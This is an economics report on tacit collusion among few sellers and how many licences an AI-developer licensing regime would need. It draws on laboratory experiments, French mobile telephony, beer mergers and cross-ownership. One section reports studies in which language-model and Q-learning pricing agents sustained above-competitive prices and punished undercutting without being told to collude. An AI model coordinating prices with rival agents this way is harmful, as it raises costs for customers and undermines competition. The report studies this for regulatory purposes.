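Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the number of firms from the incentives that usually change with it. Under ordinary rules, two-firm markets colluded more than larger ones, as in earlier experiments. They then altered the demand so that one rival in a two-firm market depressed a firm's price as much as three rivals did in a four-firm market. This made the profits from colluding, cheating and competing the same for two, three and four firms, and the number of firms no longer had any effect on average output or profit. For a regulator, this means that an extra licence helps to the extent that the new company takes business from the others. A fifth licensee that sold only to the armed forces, for example, would barely change the incentives of the other four.

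In most of these experiments, a firm that retaliates by flooding the market hurts loyal rivals along with the cheat. *Collusion Among Many Firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015) tested what happens when a firm can punish one particular rival. In the baseline markets, without targeted punishment, collusion faded as firms were added, as usual. With it, larger groups managed to collude too. AI developers might be able to punish a rival this way if they could offer discounts only to the customers of the company that had cut its price.

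### What talking adds

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, measured how much firms gain from communicating in markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Students played the firms, and each group stayed together throughout. Their product cost nothing to make, and 300 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 100, all bought from the cheapest seller. Each group played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

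| Sellers | Average selling price in silence | With messages | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Under the incentive condition, up to six firms could have sustained the full price of 100, because from round 21 of each phase the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. Yet four sellers without messages ended up at 6, because they had no shared understanding of what to charge. Some participants in the larger groups kept posting high prices, apparently to invite the others to follow, but one seller who stayed low was enough to spoil the attempt. Eight sellers were too many to collude under the condition, but with messages they still averaged 55, although their price was falling over time.

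Four sellers gained the most from talking and two the least, which supports Garrod and Olczak's account of why pairs seldom need a cartel.

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for six groups of four, which could talk in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Practice alone cannot explain the difference, because groups that were silent in both phases averaged less than 6 in the second. Once four sellers have agreed on a price, they can apparently sustain much of it for some time without talking again.

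### When software sets the prices

Firms increasingly leave pricing to software. The central early study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and three co-authors, 2020), tested programs that used Q-learning. Such a program starts with no knowledge of the market, tries prices more or less at random and gradually repeats those that were profitable. Two programs captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over the non-collusive level, three captured about 64% and four about 56%. They had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of programs grew, but four still captured more than half of the extra profit, whereas four students who could not communicate had captured none. The programs needed a very long training period to reach these results, which made some economists doubt that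 any real firm would use them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. Both charged more than the non-collusive price. Prices were sensitive to small changes in wording, and were higher when the instructions stressed profitability than when they mentioned that cheaper products sell more. The models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, compared with a non-collusive price of 1.47 and a monopoly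 price of 1.92. All these pricing experiments had two sellers, so they cannot show how a third or fourth would change the results.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers from two to five in the same kind of market, with each seller a copy of a small open model from DeepSeek. They report prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for two, three, four and five sellers. However, they measure every price against 1.47, the non-collusive price for two firms, and the non-collusive price falls as firms are added. The results for four and five sellers look less reassuring when measured against the correct benchmark for each number of firms, which can be calculated from the demand formula.

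| Sellers | Non-collusive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Share of the distance to monopoly | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% | never, in 1,000 rounds |

Three copies of the program reached the monopoly price. Four charged about 23% above their non-collusive price and five about 15%, even though the figure for five uses the lowest price any seller charged in the last round. Prices still dropped clearly between three sellers and four, as they did among students in the 1,200-round experiments, but the programs' prices stayed well above the competitive level.

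Other experiments find high prices among four or five sellers too. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, a study from January 2026, had five GPT-4 firms of unequal size choose quantities. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, restricted their output and kept the price above the non-collusive level. The smallest produced more than its non-collusive output and profited from the higher price.

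Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, kept the number of sellers at four and varied the models that ran them. He used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible. The 11 kinds of market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model, and he ran each kind 20 times for 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, four of Gemini 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model only 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. When each seller ran a different model, the sellers captured an average of 2%, and half of the runs ended close to the non-collusive outcome.

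"Four are many" therefore fails as a rule for identical language models. It holds up better in mixed markets, which are also more likely among licensees, since a company that builds a frontier model is unlikely to let a competitor's model set its prices. However, the difference between mixed and uniform markets is no longer statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. It may also be due largely to GPT-5 nano, which kept most markets containing it from settling. Markets with two Geminis and two Claudes captured 92%, more than markets with only Gemini or only Claude.

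It is also doubtful that all these high prices are tacit collusion in the strict sense. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about one time in five. A seller that dropped its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, often without retaliation, but the models kept their prices high anyway. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Such prices look more like inertia than fear of retaliation. A more capable model that tested its rivals might bring prices down, or it might equally learn to punish undercutting. Keppo and colleagues found that two copies of the newer GPT-5 mini charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and that an instruction not to collude brought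 their prices down almost to cost. A regulator could not count on firms to add that instruction, or easily check that they had.

### From students to AI companies

Students in identical roles differ from AI companies in ways that could make the experiments either overstate or understate collusion. Identical sellers have an obvious common price, which licensees would lack, so the experiments may exaggerate collusion. Experiments by Horstmann and colleagues suggest that fewer sellers still collude more when firms are unequal, but not that the level of collusion stays the same.

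The information that participants receive probably has the opposite effect. In the 1,200-round experiment they saw every rival's profit, and copying whoever earns most leads firms to produce more and more. This would explain why the groups of four earned little more than half of the non-collusive profit in the last 400 rounds, which patient self-interest cannot explain. An AI developer rarely sees what a rival earns on a single model, and it employs people who can work out that producing too much loses money. Four AI companies might therefore charge the non-collusive price or more, even though prices in the four-student groups fell below it.

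Professional experience may also matter, but there is little evidence. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite an experiment by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs of students colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. The payments also don't resemble a company's stakes, since participants in the communication experiment earned about £14 on average.

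The biggest difference between the laboratory and a licensed market is that experimenters can guarantee that four sellers have never communicated about prices, but no licensing authority can guarantee this of AI developers. Executives of AI companies speak at the same conferences, announce plans in interviews and hire one another's staff. The groups of four that kept a price of 67 after their messages stopped had talked for only 29 minutes in all.

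For these reasons, the experiments show more reliably that a number of sellers is too small than that it is large enough. Horstmann repeats an argument by the economist Charles Plott that a rule which fails in the simple conditions of a laboratory is unlikely to work in a real market. Two sellers often collude in the laboratory without communicating, and three do so if they play for long enough, so a regulator that granted two or three licences would need a particular reason to expect rivalry. The finding that four students compete when they do not communicate carries less weight, because four sellers who have once talked, or who run the same software, may not compete. Fonseca and Normann themselves warn against inferring a magic number from results that depend on the rules of the game.

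## Evidence from mobile telephony and other concentrated markets

Mobile telephony is the closest real-world test of a licensed oligopoly. Operators need radio spectrum, and governments decide how many companies receive it. Most countries have three or four networks. Their managers have billions of euros at stake rather than £14, and they face the same rivals for decades. But researchers cannot rerun a national market with a different number of operators, and they can observe firms' prices but not the reasons for them. To detect tacit collusion, they have to estimate what each firm would have done if it had not feared retaliation, and compare that with what it did.

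### The fourth operator in France

For most of the 2000s, France had three mobile networks, run by Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom. Many smaller companies resold capacity on those networks, but the government still thought competition was weak. It invited applications for a fourth licence, and the telecoms regulator, Arcep, awarded it to Free Mobile in 2010.

Free launched in January 2012. It sold plans only online, with no handset and no minimum term, and charged about €11.50 a month on average. The three established operators charged averages of between €26 and €32 for services under their own names. In the months before Free's launch, each had introduced a cheap online brand on a small scale: Sosh from Orange, RED from SFR and B&You from Bouygues. Within days of the launch, they reworked these brands to match Free's plans, at around €16. By the end of 2014, Free had 20% of the market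 and the three cheap brands together had 14%.

Marketing people call such products fighting brands. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, argue that the three operators had not used them against one another earlier because they were tacitly colluding on their range of products while competing on price. An operator that launched a cheap plan would have taken customers from the other two. But if all three launched one, each would have lost many buyers of its own expensive plans to cheaper ones.

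To test this, Bourreau and colleagues used survey data on mobile subscriptions from late 2011 to 2014 to estimate how customers would move between plans if prices or the available plans changed. They then calculated each operator's profit for all 16 combinations of Free and the three cheap brands being present or absent.

They first asked whether the operators could have acted as they did without fear of retaliation. If Free had stayed out, Orange would have gained €429 million, before running costs, by being the only one to launch a cheap brand. Its restraint therefore makes sense only if the brand cost more than that to run. Once Free had entered and the other two had launched their brands, Orange would have lost €354 million by withholding its own, so launching it made sense only if the brand cost less than €354 million to run. No cost satisfies both conditions, and the same contradiction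 arises for SFR and Bouygues.

The contradiction disappears if each operator expected the other two to respond to a cheap brand by permanently running their own. The incentive condition for price cuts then applies to product launches. Suppose a brand cost €170 million to run. The profit estimates imply that Bouygues would have gained €232 million by launching first and lost €25 million in each later period, so it would have held back only if its discount factor was at least 0.90. Orange would have needed only 0.41 and SFR 0.19. Bouygues, the smallest of the three, was therefore the most likely to launch first. Free's arrival raised all three thresholds because the operators had less profit to protect by holding back and a cheap brand could also win customers from Free.

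The authors acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because it concerns incentives and includes no record of what managers were thinking. For Bouygues, the explanation holds only if its brand cost between €145 million and €194 million to run, and nobody observed the actual cost. The authors also assume that the operators set prices independently, so their method could not have detected collusion on price. The published article calls the launches "difficult to rationalize" as independent decisions, which is more cautious than the January 2021 draft, where the authors said the launches could not be rationalized that way.

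Their case is stronger because the other explanations are weak. Established operators in 23 other OECD countries launched cheap brands at some point, and in 20 of those countries the first appeared before 2011, so the idea was not new when the French brands launched that year. It is also unlikely that the three operators lacked the network capacity for cheap brands until Free took some of their customers, because operators elsewhere in Europe launched such brands despite similar limits.

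In 2005 the French competition authority fined the three mobile operators €534 million for exchanging figures on new subscriptions and cancellations, and for agreeing between 2000 and 2002 to stabilise their market shares, so France is not a pure case of tacit collusion. The operators may have kept benefiting from that agreement after it ended, much as laboratory groups kept prices up after they could no longer exchange messages. The French case suggests that three licensees can avoid competing hard for years, but it does not show whether three firms that had never talked would have done the same.

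Bourreau and colleagues estimate that the fourth licence was worth €4.6 billion to consumers over three years, or 7.7% of the industry's sales. Half of the gain came from having Free's plans to choose from, 31% from the fighting brands, and only 18% from changes in the prices of existing plans. A regulator that tracked only the prices of the operators' main plans would have missed most of the benefit, and most of the earlier restraint. AI licensees could hold back in the same way if each had a small, cheap model good enough for most customers but withheld it for fear of losing sales of its expensive one.

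France may soon return to three operators. In June 2026 Orange, Bouygues and Free's parent company, Iliad, agreed to buy SFR for €20.35 billion (Arcep, *Takeover of SFR*, 2026). The competition authority must approve the division of SFR among them and expects this to take at least 18 months (Autorité de la concurrence, *Telecoms*, 2026). An authority that issued four AI licences would likewise need the power to stop the holders from buying one another.

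### Bills and investment when four operators become three

The French evidence covers only one country and an unusually aggressive entrant, Free. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2017), in *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications*, compared operators' prices and accounts across 33 OECD countries between 2002 and 2014. They estimate that a merger reducing four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by 16.3% on average and each operator's capital spending by 19.3%, according to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2017).

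Operators cite investment as a reason to allow mergers, and Reuters reports that they have long complained of the European Commission's reluctance to approve such deals (Foo, in *Orange, Iliad, Bouygues' SFR deal faces French antitrust scrutiny*). But if a merger reduced four operators to three and each then spent 19.3% more, total investment would still fall by about a tenth. Each would have to spend a third more to keep the total level. Genakos and colleagues found no conclusive effect on total investment. Customers could still gain if one large network served them better than two smaller ones that duplicated each other's masts, and a similar argument would apply to AI companies that duplicated each other's data centres and training runs.

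These estimates cannot show whether operators collude. In the made-up market from the earlier sections, when firms choose their output independently, going from four firms to three raises the price from $36 to $40, or 11%, even though no firm fears retaliation. A 16% rise in phone bills could therefore be ordinary oligopoly pricing, tacit collusion or a mixture. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator would need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Banning the exchange of sales figures, for instance, would do nothing about ordinary oligopoly pricing.

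Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on prices. Bourreau and colleagues estimate that Free's entry without the fighting brands would have led Orange to cut its prices by 1.3%, SFR to cut its prices by 2.4%, and Bouygues to raise its prices by 0.7%. The two results are compatible if most of the savings went to customers who switched to cheaper plans. Bourreau and colleagues also cite research by Xiao and Orazem on American broadband, which found that a fourth provider had only a marginal effect on competition.

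### Small towns and the third seller

A market can also have few sellers because it has few customers. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, used this to measure competition without data on firms' costs. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns, and estimated how many people a town needed to support one firm, two firms, and so on up to five.

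If fees stayed the same when a second doctor arrived, two doctors would need twice as many people as one. If competition pushed fees down, each would need more patients to cover the rent, so the town would have to be more than twice as large. One doctor needed an estimated 700 to 900 people, and two needed about four times as many, or nearly twice as many per doctor.

| Rise in customers needed per firm | Second firm arrives | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
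|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 98% | 10% | 0% | −5% |
| Dentists | 76% | 9% | −2% | −6% |
| Druggists | 108% | 58% | 16% | 3% |
| Tyre dealers | 85% | 28% | 4% | 2% |
| Plumbers | 6% | 0% | 3% | −4% |
| Made-up market, no collusion | 13% | 19% | 17% | 15% |

The figures for the five trades come from versions of the estimates that leave out variables with little influence. The last row gives the results for the made-up market if its firms had fixed costs and chose their output independently. The fourth and fifth firms still lower the price noticeably in that market, whereas in the towns most of the change came with the second and third firms. This surprised Bresnahan and Reiss, who had expected a more gradual decline.

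The method measures how competition changes as firms arrive, and a stable cartel would give the same figures as perfect competition, so the results do not establish that three firms are enough. If every new doctor joined a cartel and charged the monopoly fee, five doctors would need exactly five times as many people as one, and the table would show zeros throughout. The plumbers' figures are close to zero, which might mean that plumbers compete fiercely as soon as there are two of them or that they hardly compete at all.

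To check, the researchers telephoned tyre dealers and asked what they charged. Towns with three to five dealers had lower prices than towns with one or two, but prices were much the same whether there were three dealers or five. Prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and another 20% lower in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 200 dealers. Competition in the towns therefore stopped increasing while prices were still well above those in a crowded market. The data cannot show whether the dealers were colluding tacitly or just enjoying the ordinary advantages of having few rivals.

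Car dealers, whom Bresnahan and Reiss examined separately, were an exception. The fourth dealer in a town changed competition more than the third, apparently because it was usually the second to sell General Motors cars. This matches the laboratory finding that an extra firm matters to the extent that it takes business from the others. An AI regulator therefore has a reason to give the last licence to a company that sells much the same services as the existing licensees.

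### Beer prices after MillerCoors

The clearest attempt to separate tacit collusion from ordinary market power concerns American beer. In June 2008 the Justice Department allowed the brewers SABMiller and Molson Coors to combine their American operations in a joint venture, MillerCoors. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, the department expected shipping costs to fall because each brewer could use the other's plants. It also found that Miller and Coors competed mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, and little with each other, so it saw no reason for the combined firm to raise prices much on its own.

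Soon after the MillerCoors deal closed, MillerCoors and its rival Anheuser-Busch both raised prices abruptly. Anheuser-Busch's increase does not prove collusion, because when one brewer charges more, the other loses fewer customers by following and would raise its price somewhat even without any understanding. Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, therefore estimated how drinkers switch between brands and calculated what the brewers would have charged after the merger if each had set its prices independently. Actual prices were 6% to 8% higher, and mark-ups 17% to 18% higher. They also tested whether independent pricing could explain the increases and rejected that explanation.

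*The Market Power Effects of a Merger*, an earlier draft by Miller and Weinberg (2016), reports that the two brewers' prices also rose relative to imported beer and that the merger substantially reduced costs. The Justice Department had thus been right about the savings, but it had underestimated the chance that two large brewers would find it easier to coordinate than three. In a later court filing, the department alleged that Anheuser-Busch announced its yearly price increases in advance, which would have made it easy for a rival to follow.

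The conclusion depends on the estimates of demand and costs, and Miller and Weinberg told the Daily Herald (*Critics worry lack of competition could boost beer prices*) that the data alone could not rule out every alternative. *Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) found a milder effect by comparing parts of the country where the merger raised concentration a lot with parts where it mainly cut shipping costs. Higher concentration raised prices by 2% on average, and lower shipping costs offset almost all of this. But if the brewers had begun to coordinate nationwide, prices would have risen everywhere, and a comparison between regions could easily miss the increase. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they appear.

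### Where enforcers draw the line

American authorities presume a risk of coordination at higher numbers of firms than most of this research would suggest. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 3* treats a market as prone to coordination if a merger significantly increases concentration and leaves the Herfindahl index above 1,800, which is between the levels for five and six equal firms. Because a merger makes the firms unequal, the agencies would also presume against a merger that reduced seven equal firms to six, since it would raise the index to 1,837.

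The guidelines date from the Biden administration but still apply, as Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed in February 2025 (Axinn, *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*). In January 2026 one of the commission's lawyers said that it was using them to assess AI mergers (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

Companies can rebut the presumption, and authorities do not always act on it. The 2020 merger of T-Mobile and Sprint reduced the number of national mobile operators in the United States from four to three. Microeconomic Insights' *Fighting brands, competition, and consumers* reports that government staff had worried about coordination, particularly because both companies had a record of undercutting the market leaders. T-Mobile replied that the merger would make it a "super-maverick". Bourreau and colleagues doubt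 this given the French case, because a company that grows has more expensive plans of its own to protect.

European practice has been much narrower. Davies and two co-authors, cited by Garrod and Olczak, reviewed 62 mergers in which the European Commission might have objected on grounds of tacit collusion. The Commission almost never did so unless the merger would leave two similar firms, even though the cartels it prosecuted often had more than two members.

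The European cases partly reflect what officials could prove in court. In 2002 European judges annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between the tour operators Airtours and First Choice, which would have left three large sellers of British package holidays. The Commission had to show that the three could monitor one another, could punish a company that broke ranks, and had little to fear from outsiders. This is easier to show for two similar firms than for three or four. The American presumption also covers mergers that raise prices without any collusion, so seven and two are not rival estimates of how many firms can collude. The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, for deals notified from January 2027. They include a "shield" to protect innovation, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026).

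### What carries over to AI developers

The French case is relevant to AI because the state limited entry and the established firms knew it. It also suggests that resellers cannot take the place of another licensed competitor. Companies that rented capacity from the three French networks served about 15% of subscribers, but they could not undercut the networks for long because they depended on them for supply. Businesses that build products on a licensee's AI model would be in the same position, because the licensee could raise their prices for access.

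The small-town results transfer less well to AI. A tyre dealer 20 miles from the next town has its customers largely to itself, whereas an AI model can serve anyone with an internet connection. Bresnahan and Reiss found that in very isolated towns, the arrival of a second doctor raised the number of people each doctor needed by 93%. In a sample that included counties close to other towns, it raised the number by only 5%, presumably because a lone doctor there already had competitors in nearby towns. Similarly, the number of AI licensees in one country would matter less if customers could lawfully buy from developers elsewhere.

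Beer and mobile phone service also change slowly. More than 99% of French people already had mobile service, so the operators were competing for a fixed number of customers, and they could copy a cheap plan within days. AI developers serve a growing market, and a company that falls behind on a new model may need months to catch up. Evidence from mature industries is therefore of little use in predicting whether licensees would hold back a stronger model. It is more useful for predicting competition on prices and on cheaper versions of existing models, which a rival could match about as quickly as the French operators matched Free.

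Free also received help that a new AI licensee might not get. In 2012 it had too few masts of its own for national coverage, so it rented access to Orange's network. The fourth licence included rules on access to the established operators' older networks and on the fees they charged for connecting calls. A licence alone would not give a new AI developer the chips, data centres and trained model it would need before it could take customers from its rivals.

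## Why the number of licences can overstate the number of rivals

Five licences create five rivals only if five companies of similar strength each make their own decisions. The effective number of rivals is the number of independent decision-makers after adjusting for unequal size, shared owners and shared suppliers. It can be well below the number of licences, and no single formula accounts for all the reasons why.

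### Unequal computing capacity

AI developers need computing capacity to serve customers as well as to train models. A company that cuts its price can take only as many customers as its data centres can handle, and rivals that want to retaliate face the same limit. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, analyse how these limits affect tacit collusion when firms' capacities differ.

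Suppose that 100 customers will each pay up to $10 a month above the cost of serving them, and that five licensees can serve 24 customers each. If they collude, each serves 20 customers and earns $200 a month. A company that cheats can gain $40 by serving four more. In the price war that follows, its rivals can serve 96 customers, leaving it only four at the full price. It then earns $40 a month, $160 less than under collusion. Collusion therefore holds at any discount factor of 0.20 or more.

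Now suppose one company can serve 60 customers and the other four can serve 15 each. If they share customers in proportion to capacity, the split that best supports collusion, the largest company serves 50 and earns $500. It would gain $100 by cheating. Its rivals could take only 60 customers in a price war, so it would keep the other 40 at the full price and lose just $100 a month. The critical discount factor rises to 0.50. Collusion is harder because the other companies can do little harm to the one with the most capacity.

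Customers would still be worse off in the unequal market if all five companies set their prices independently. The largest company can always earn $400 from the 40 customers the others cannot serve, so it never charges less than $6.67. The small companies can charge just under that and still fill their capacity. Customers pay at least $8 above cost on average, against $2 when the five companies are equal. A regulator could therefore find no collusion and still have a dominant firm to deal with. The Herfindahl index, measured by capacity, rises from 2,000 to 3,125, which reflects the dominance but not the greater difficulty of colluding.

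The effect of inequality can reverse when capacity is plentiful. If the five companies had room for 60 customers each, the critical discount factor would be 0.67. If four had room for 25 each and the fifth for 200, it would be 0.50. In the second case, the four smaller companies could serve the whole market and leave a cheat with nothing, while the largest would have no use for half its capacity.

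Frontier developers are probably closer to the first case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. As long as capacity is short, a rule that gave every licensee the same computing power would remove one company's dominance but make collusion easier.

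Compte and colleagues raise the same concern about merger remedies, using Nestlé's 1992 bid for the bottled-water company Perrier. Perrier had the capacity to supply more than 13.7 billion litres a year when the French market was 5.25 billion, while Nestlé and its rival BSN could supply 1.8 billion each. Their formula gives a critical discount factor of 0.59 before the merger and 0.74 after it, even though the merger would have left only two large firms. But Nestlé also planned to pass Perrier's Volvic source to BSN, which would have left two similar firms, each able to supply the whole country, and a critical discount factor of 0.50. The European Commission accepted the plan only after Nestlé agreed to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third company.

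### How a silent stake changes the gain from cheating

A silent stake gives its owner a share of a company's profit but no say in its decisions. If five licensees, A to E, split the earlier example's $24 million a month equally, each would gain $19.2 million by cheating and lose $4.8 million a month afterwards, so the critical discount factor is 0.80.

An outside investor now buys a silent 20% stake in both A and B. If A's managers care only about A's profit, their gain from cheating stays at $19.2 million. If they act in the investor's interest, they also count the $4.8 million that B would lose in the first month, so the gain falls to $14.4 million. The later loss doubles to $9.6 million a month, because both companies lose profit in a price war. A then keeps colluding at any discount factor above 0.60. As long as the two stakes are equal, this result depends on how much weight the managers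 give to the investor's stake in B, not on the size of the stakes.

If the investor is also a licensee, the stake affects its decisions directly. Suppose C owns the 20% stakes. While the group colludes, C earns $4.8 million from its own customers and $1.92 million from its shares in A and B. If it cheated, it would collect $24 million but lose the income from its shares, so its gain from cheating falls to $17.3 million.

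| Case | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later month | Critical discount factor for the companies named | Effective number of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B ignore the investor | $19.2m | $4.8m | 0.80 | 5 |
| A and B give each other's profit half weight | $16.8m | $7.2m | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| A and B give each other's profit full weight | $14.4m | $9.6m | 0.60 | 4 |
| C owns 20% of A and 20% of B | $17.3m | $6.7m | 0.72 | 4.6 |

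The last column shows how many equal, independent firms would find collusion equally hard. It assumes that the group can divide customers unevenly, giving fewer customers to companies with less reason to cheat and more customers to the others.

*Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) assumes that colluding firms divide the market equally, because an unequal division requires some firms to turn customers away, which is harder to enforce and easier for authorities to notice. On that assumption, C's stakes have no effect on whether the group can collude, because D and E own no shares in rivals and would still break up the arrangement if their discount factor were below 0.80. Among similar firms, silent stakes therefore make collusion easier only if every firm holds one in at least one rival. If each of the five firms owned 10% of each of the others, the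 critical discount factor would fall to 0.69, close to the 0.67 for three independent firms.

A stake in a rival also matters more when the person who controls a company owns little of it. Someone who owns half of one licensee and a silent 5% of another would keep colluding at a discount factor of 0.78. If they owned only 10% of the first company, they would keep colluding at 0.70, because the rival's profit would then count half as much to them as the company's own. Control and ownership can differ widely at AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share with no claim on profits.

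These results come from a model in which firms compete on price. When firms choose quantities instead, stakes in rivals also make the price war that follows cheating milder, which weakens the deterrent. Gilo and colleagues cite work by Malueg that finds the overall effect ambiguous, but they expect that in practice stakes discourage cheating on balance, since firms would otherwise have little reason to buy them. Temurshoev and Stakhovych, in *Indirect Shareholding and Tacit Collusion*, find that shareholdings between rivals may even strengthen competition when customers respond little to price.

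### Who owns shares in AI developers

Several companies that could apply for a licence own large stakes in others. Lichtenberg reports that at Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon's holding would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its loan notes into shares. Both companies also sell their own models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

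Amazon has invested in OpenAI too. In February, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip designer Nvidia (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon's investment was worth about 6% of the company at that round's valuation. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). In July, Microsoft (2026) also reported a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on its investment in Anthropic. Nvidia then committed to buy $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in a sale alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

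If Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic held the only five licences and had equal shares of the market, these stakes, treated as purely silent investments, would reduce the effective number of rivals to about 4.4. This calculation ignores Microsoft's smaller holding in Anthropic and assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic own no part of the other licensees. With customers divided equally, the stakes would not help the group collude, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have as much reason to cheat as before.

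The stakes may not be silent in practice. In its filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and says the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to anticipate or reduce. A supplier that can withhold computing capacity may have influence even without a vote. If that influence led Anthropic's managers to avoid harming Google's AI business, the loss of rivalry could be much larger than the size of Google's stake implies.

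The investments have also created competition. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) calls them hedges on the investors' own AI work. The draft essay *Competition Notions in the World of AI* notes that such deals often help competition by giving smaller developers capital and computing power. Banning stakes could leave fewer companies able to use a licence. A licensing authority could instead cap the stakes or require that they carry no votes, board seats or access to commercial information.

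### Whether common investors raise prices

Rival companies can also share an owner that does not compete with any of them. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by tmychow, lists the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz as investors in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Such an investor would profit if all three competed less fiercely, whether or not it invested with that in mind. tmychow thinks most of these investors are simply unsure which developer will win.

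The best-known evidence on common investors comes from American airlines, because large fund managers often own stock in several competing carriers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reported in 2018 that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. The main objection is that their measure combines ownership with each airline's market share on a route, and market shares and fares influence each other. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone argued in 2022 that market shares, rather than ownership, explain the correlation between the measure and fares.

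The original study contains a partial answer to this objection. Azar and his co-authors also examined the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 takeover of Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. They found that fares rose more on routes where the takeover increased common ownership.

Critics also doubt that a fund owning a few per cent of an airline could influence its fares. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz replied in 2023 that the fund doesn't need to give any instructions. They found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance where rivals had more owners in common, which would give those executives less reason to compete hard. However, a study of breakfast cereals by Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profit than with companies looking after their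 shareholders' other holdings.

The dispute is unresolved, and neither side's evidence transfers easily to AI. Venture investors may hold larger stakes than index funds and know the founders personally, but they also make most of their money when one company does extremely well. They might therefore prefer companies to compete hard for the lead rather than avoid competing.

### Rivals that meet in several markets

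Google and Microsoft compete in search, cloud computing and office software as well as AI. If either undercut the other's AI prices, the other could retaliate in all of these markets. But a firm that expected this could undercut its rival in every market at once, so competing in more markets does not automatically deter undercutting. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1990 that when identical firms with constant costs meet in identical markets, the extra contact makes no difference to whether they can sustain collusion, because a second market doubles both the gain from undercutting and the loss from retaliation.

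Contact across markets does help firms collude when their positions differ from one market to another. Suppose one company has 80% of search and 20% of office software, the other has the reverse, and both markets are equally profitable. In either market alone, the company with 20% would cheat unless its discount factor was at least 0.80. Across both markets, each company earns half of the total profit, so a discount factor of 0.50 is enough. The company that is weak in search holds back there to protect its position in office software.

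Contact across markets also makes collusion easier when two firms have more than enough reason to collude in one market, as in the earlier example of two AI licensees that were also the only sellers of cloud computing. With five licensees instead of three, this contact lowers the critical discount factor from 0.80 to 0.71, the same as for 3.5 independent firms. But the two cloud sellers would have to accept about 7% of the AI market each and leave 29% to each of the other three. Companies spending heavily to lead in AI are unlikely to do that, so the effect on real licensees would probably be smaller.

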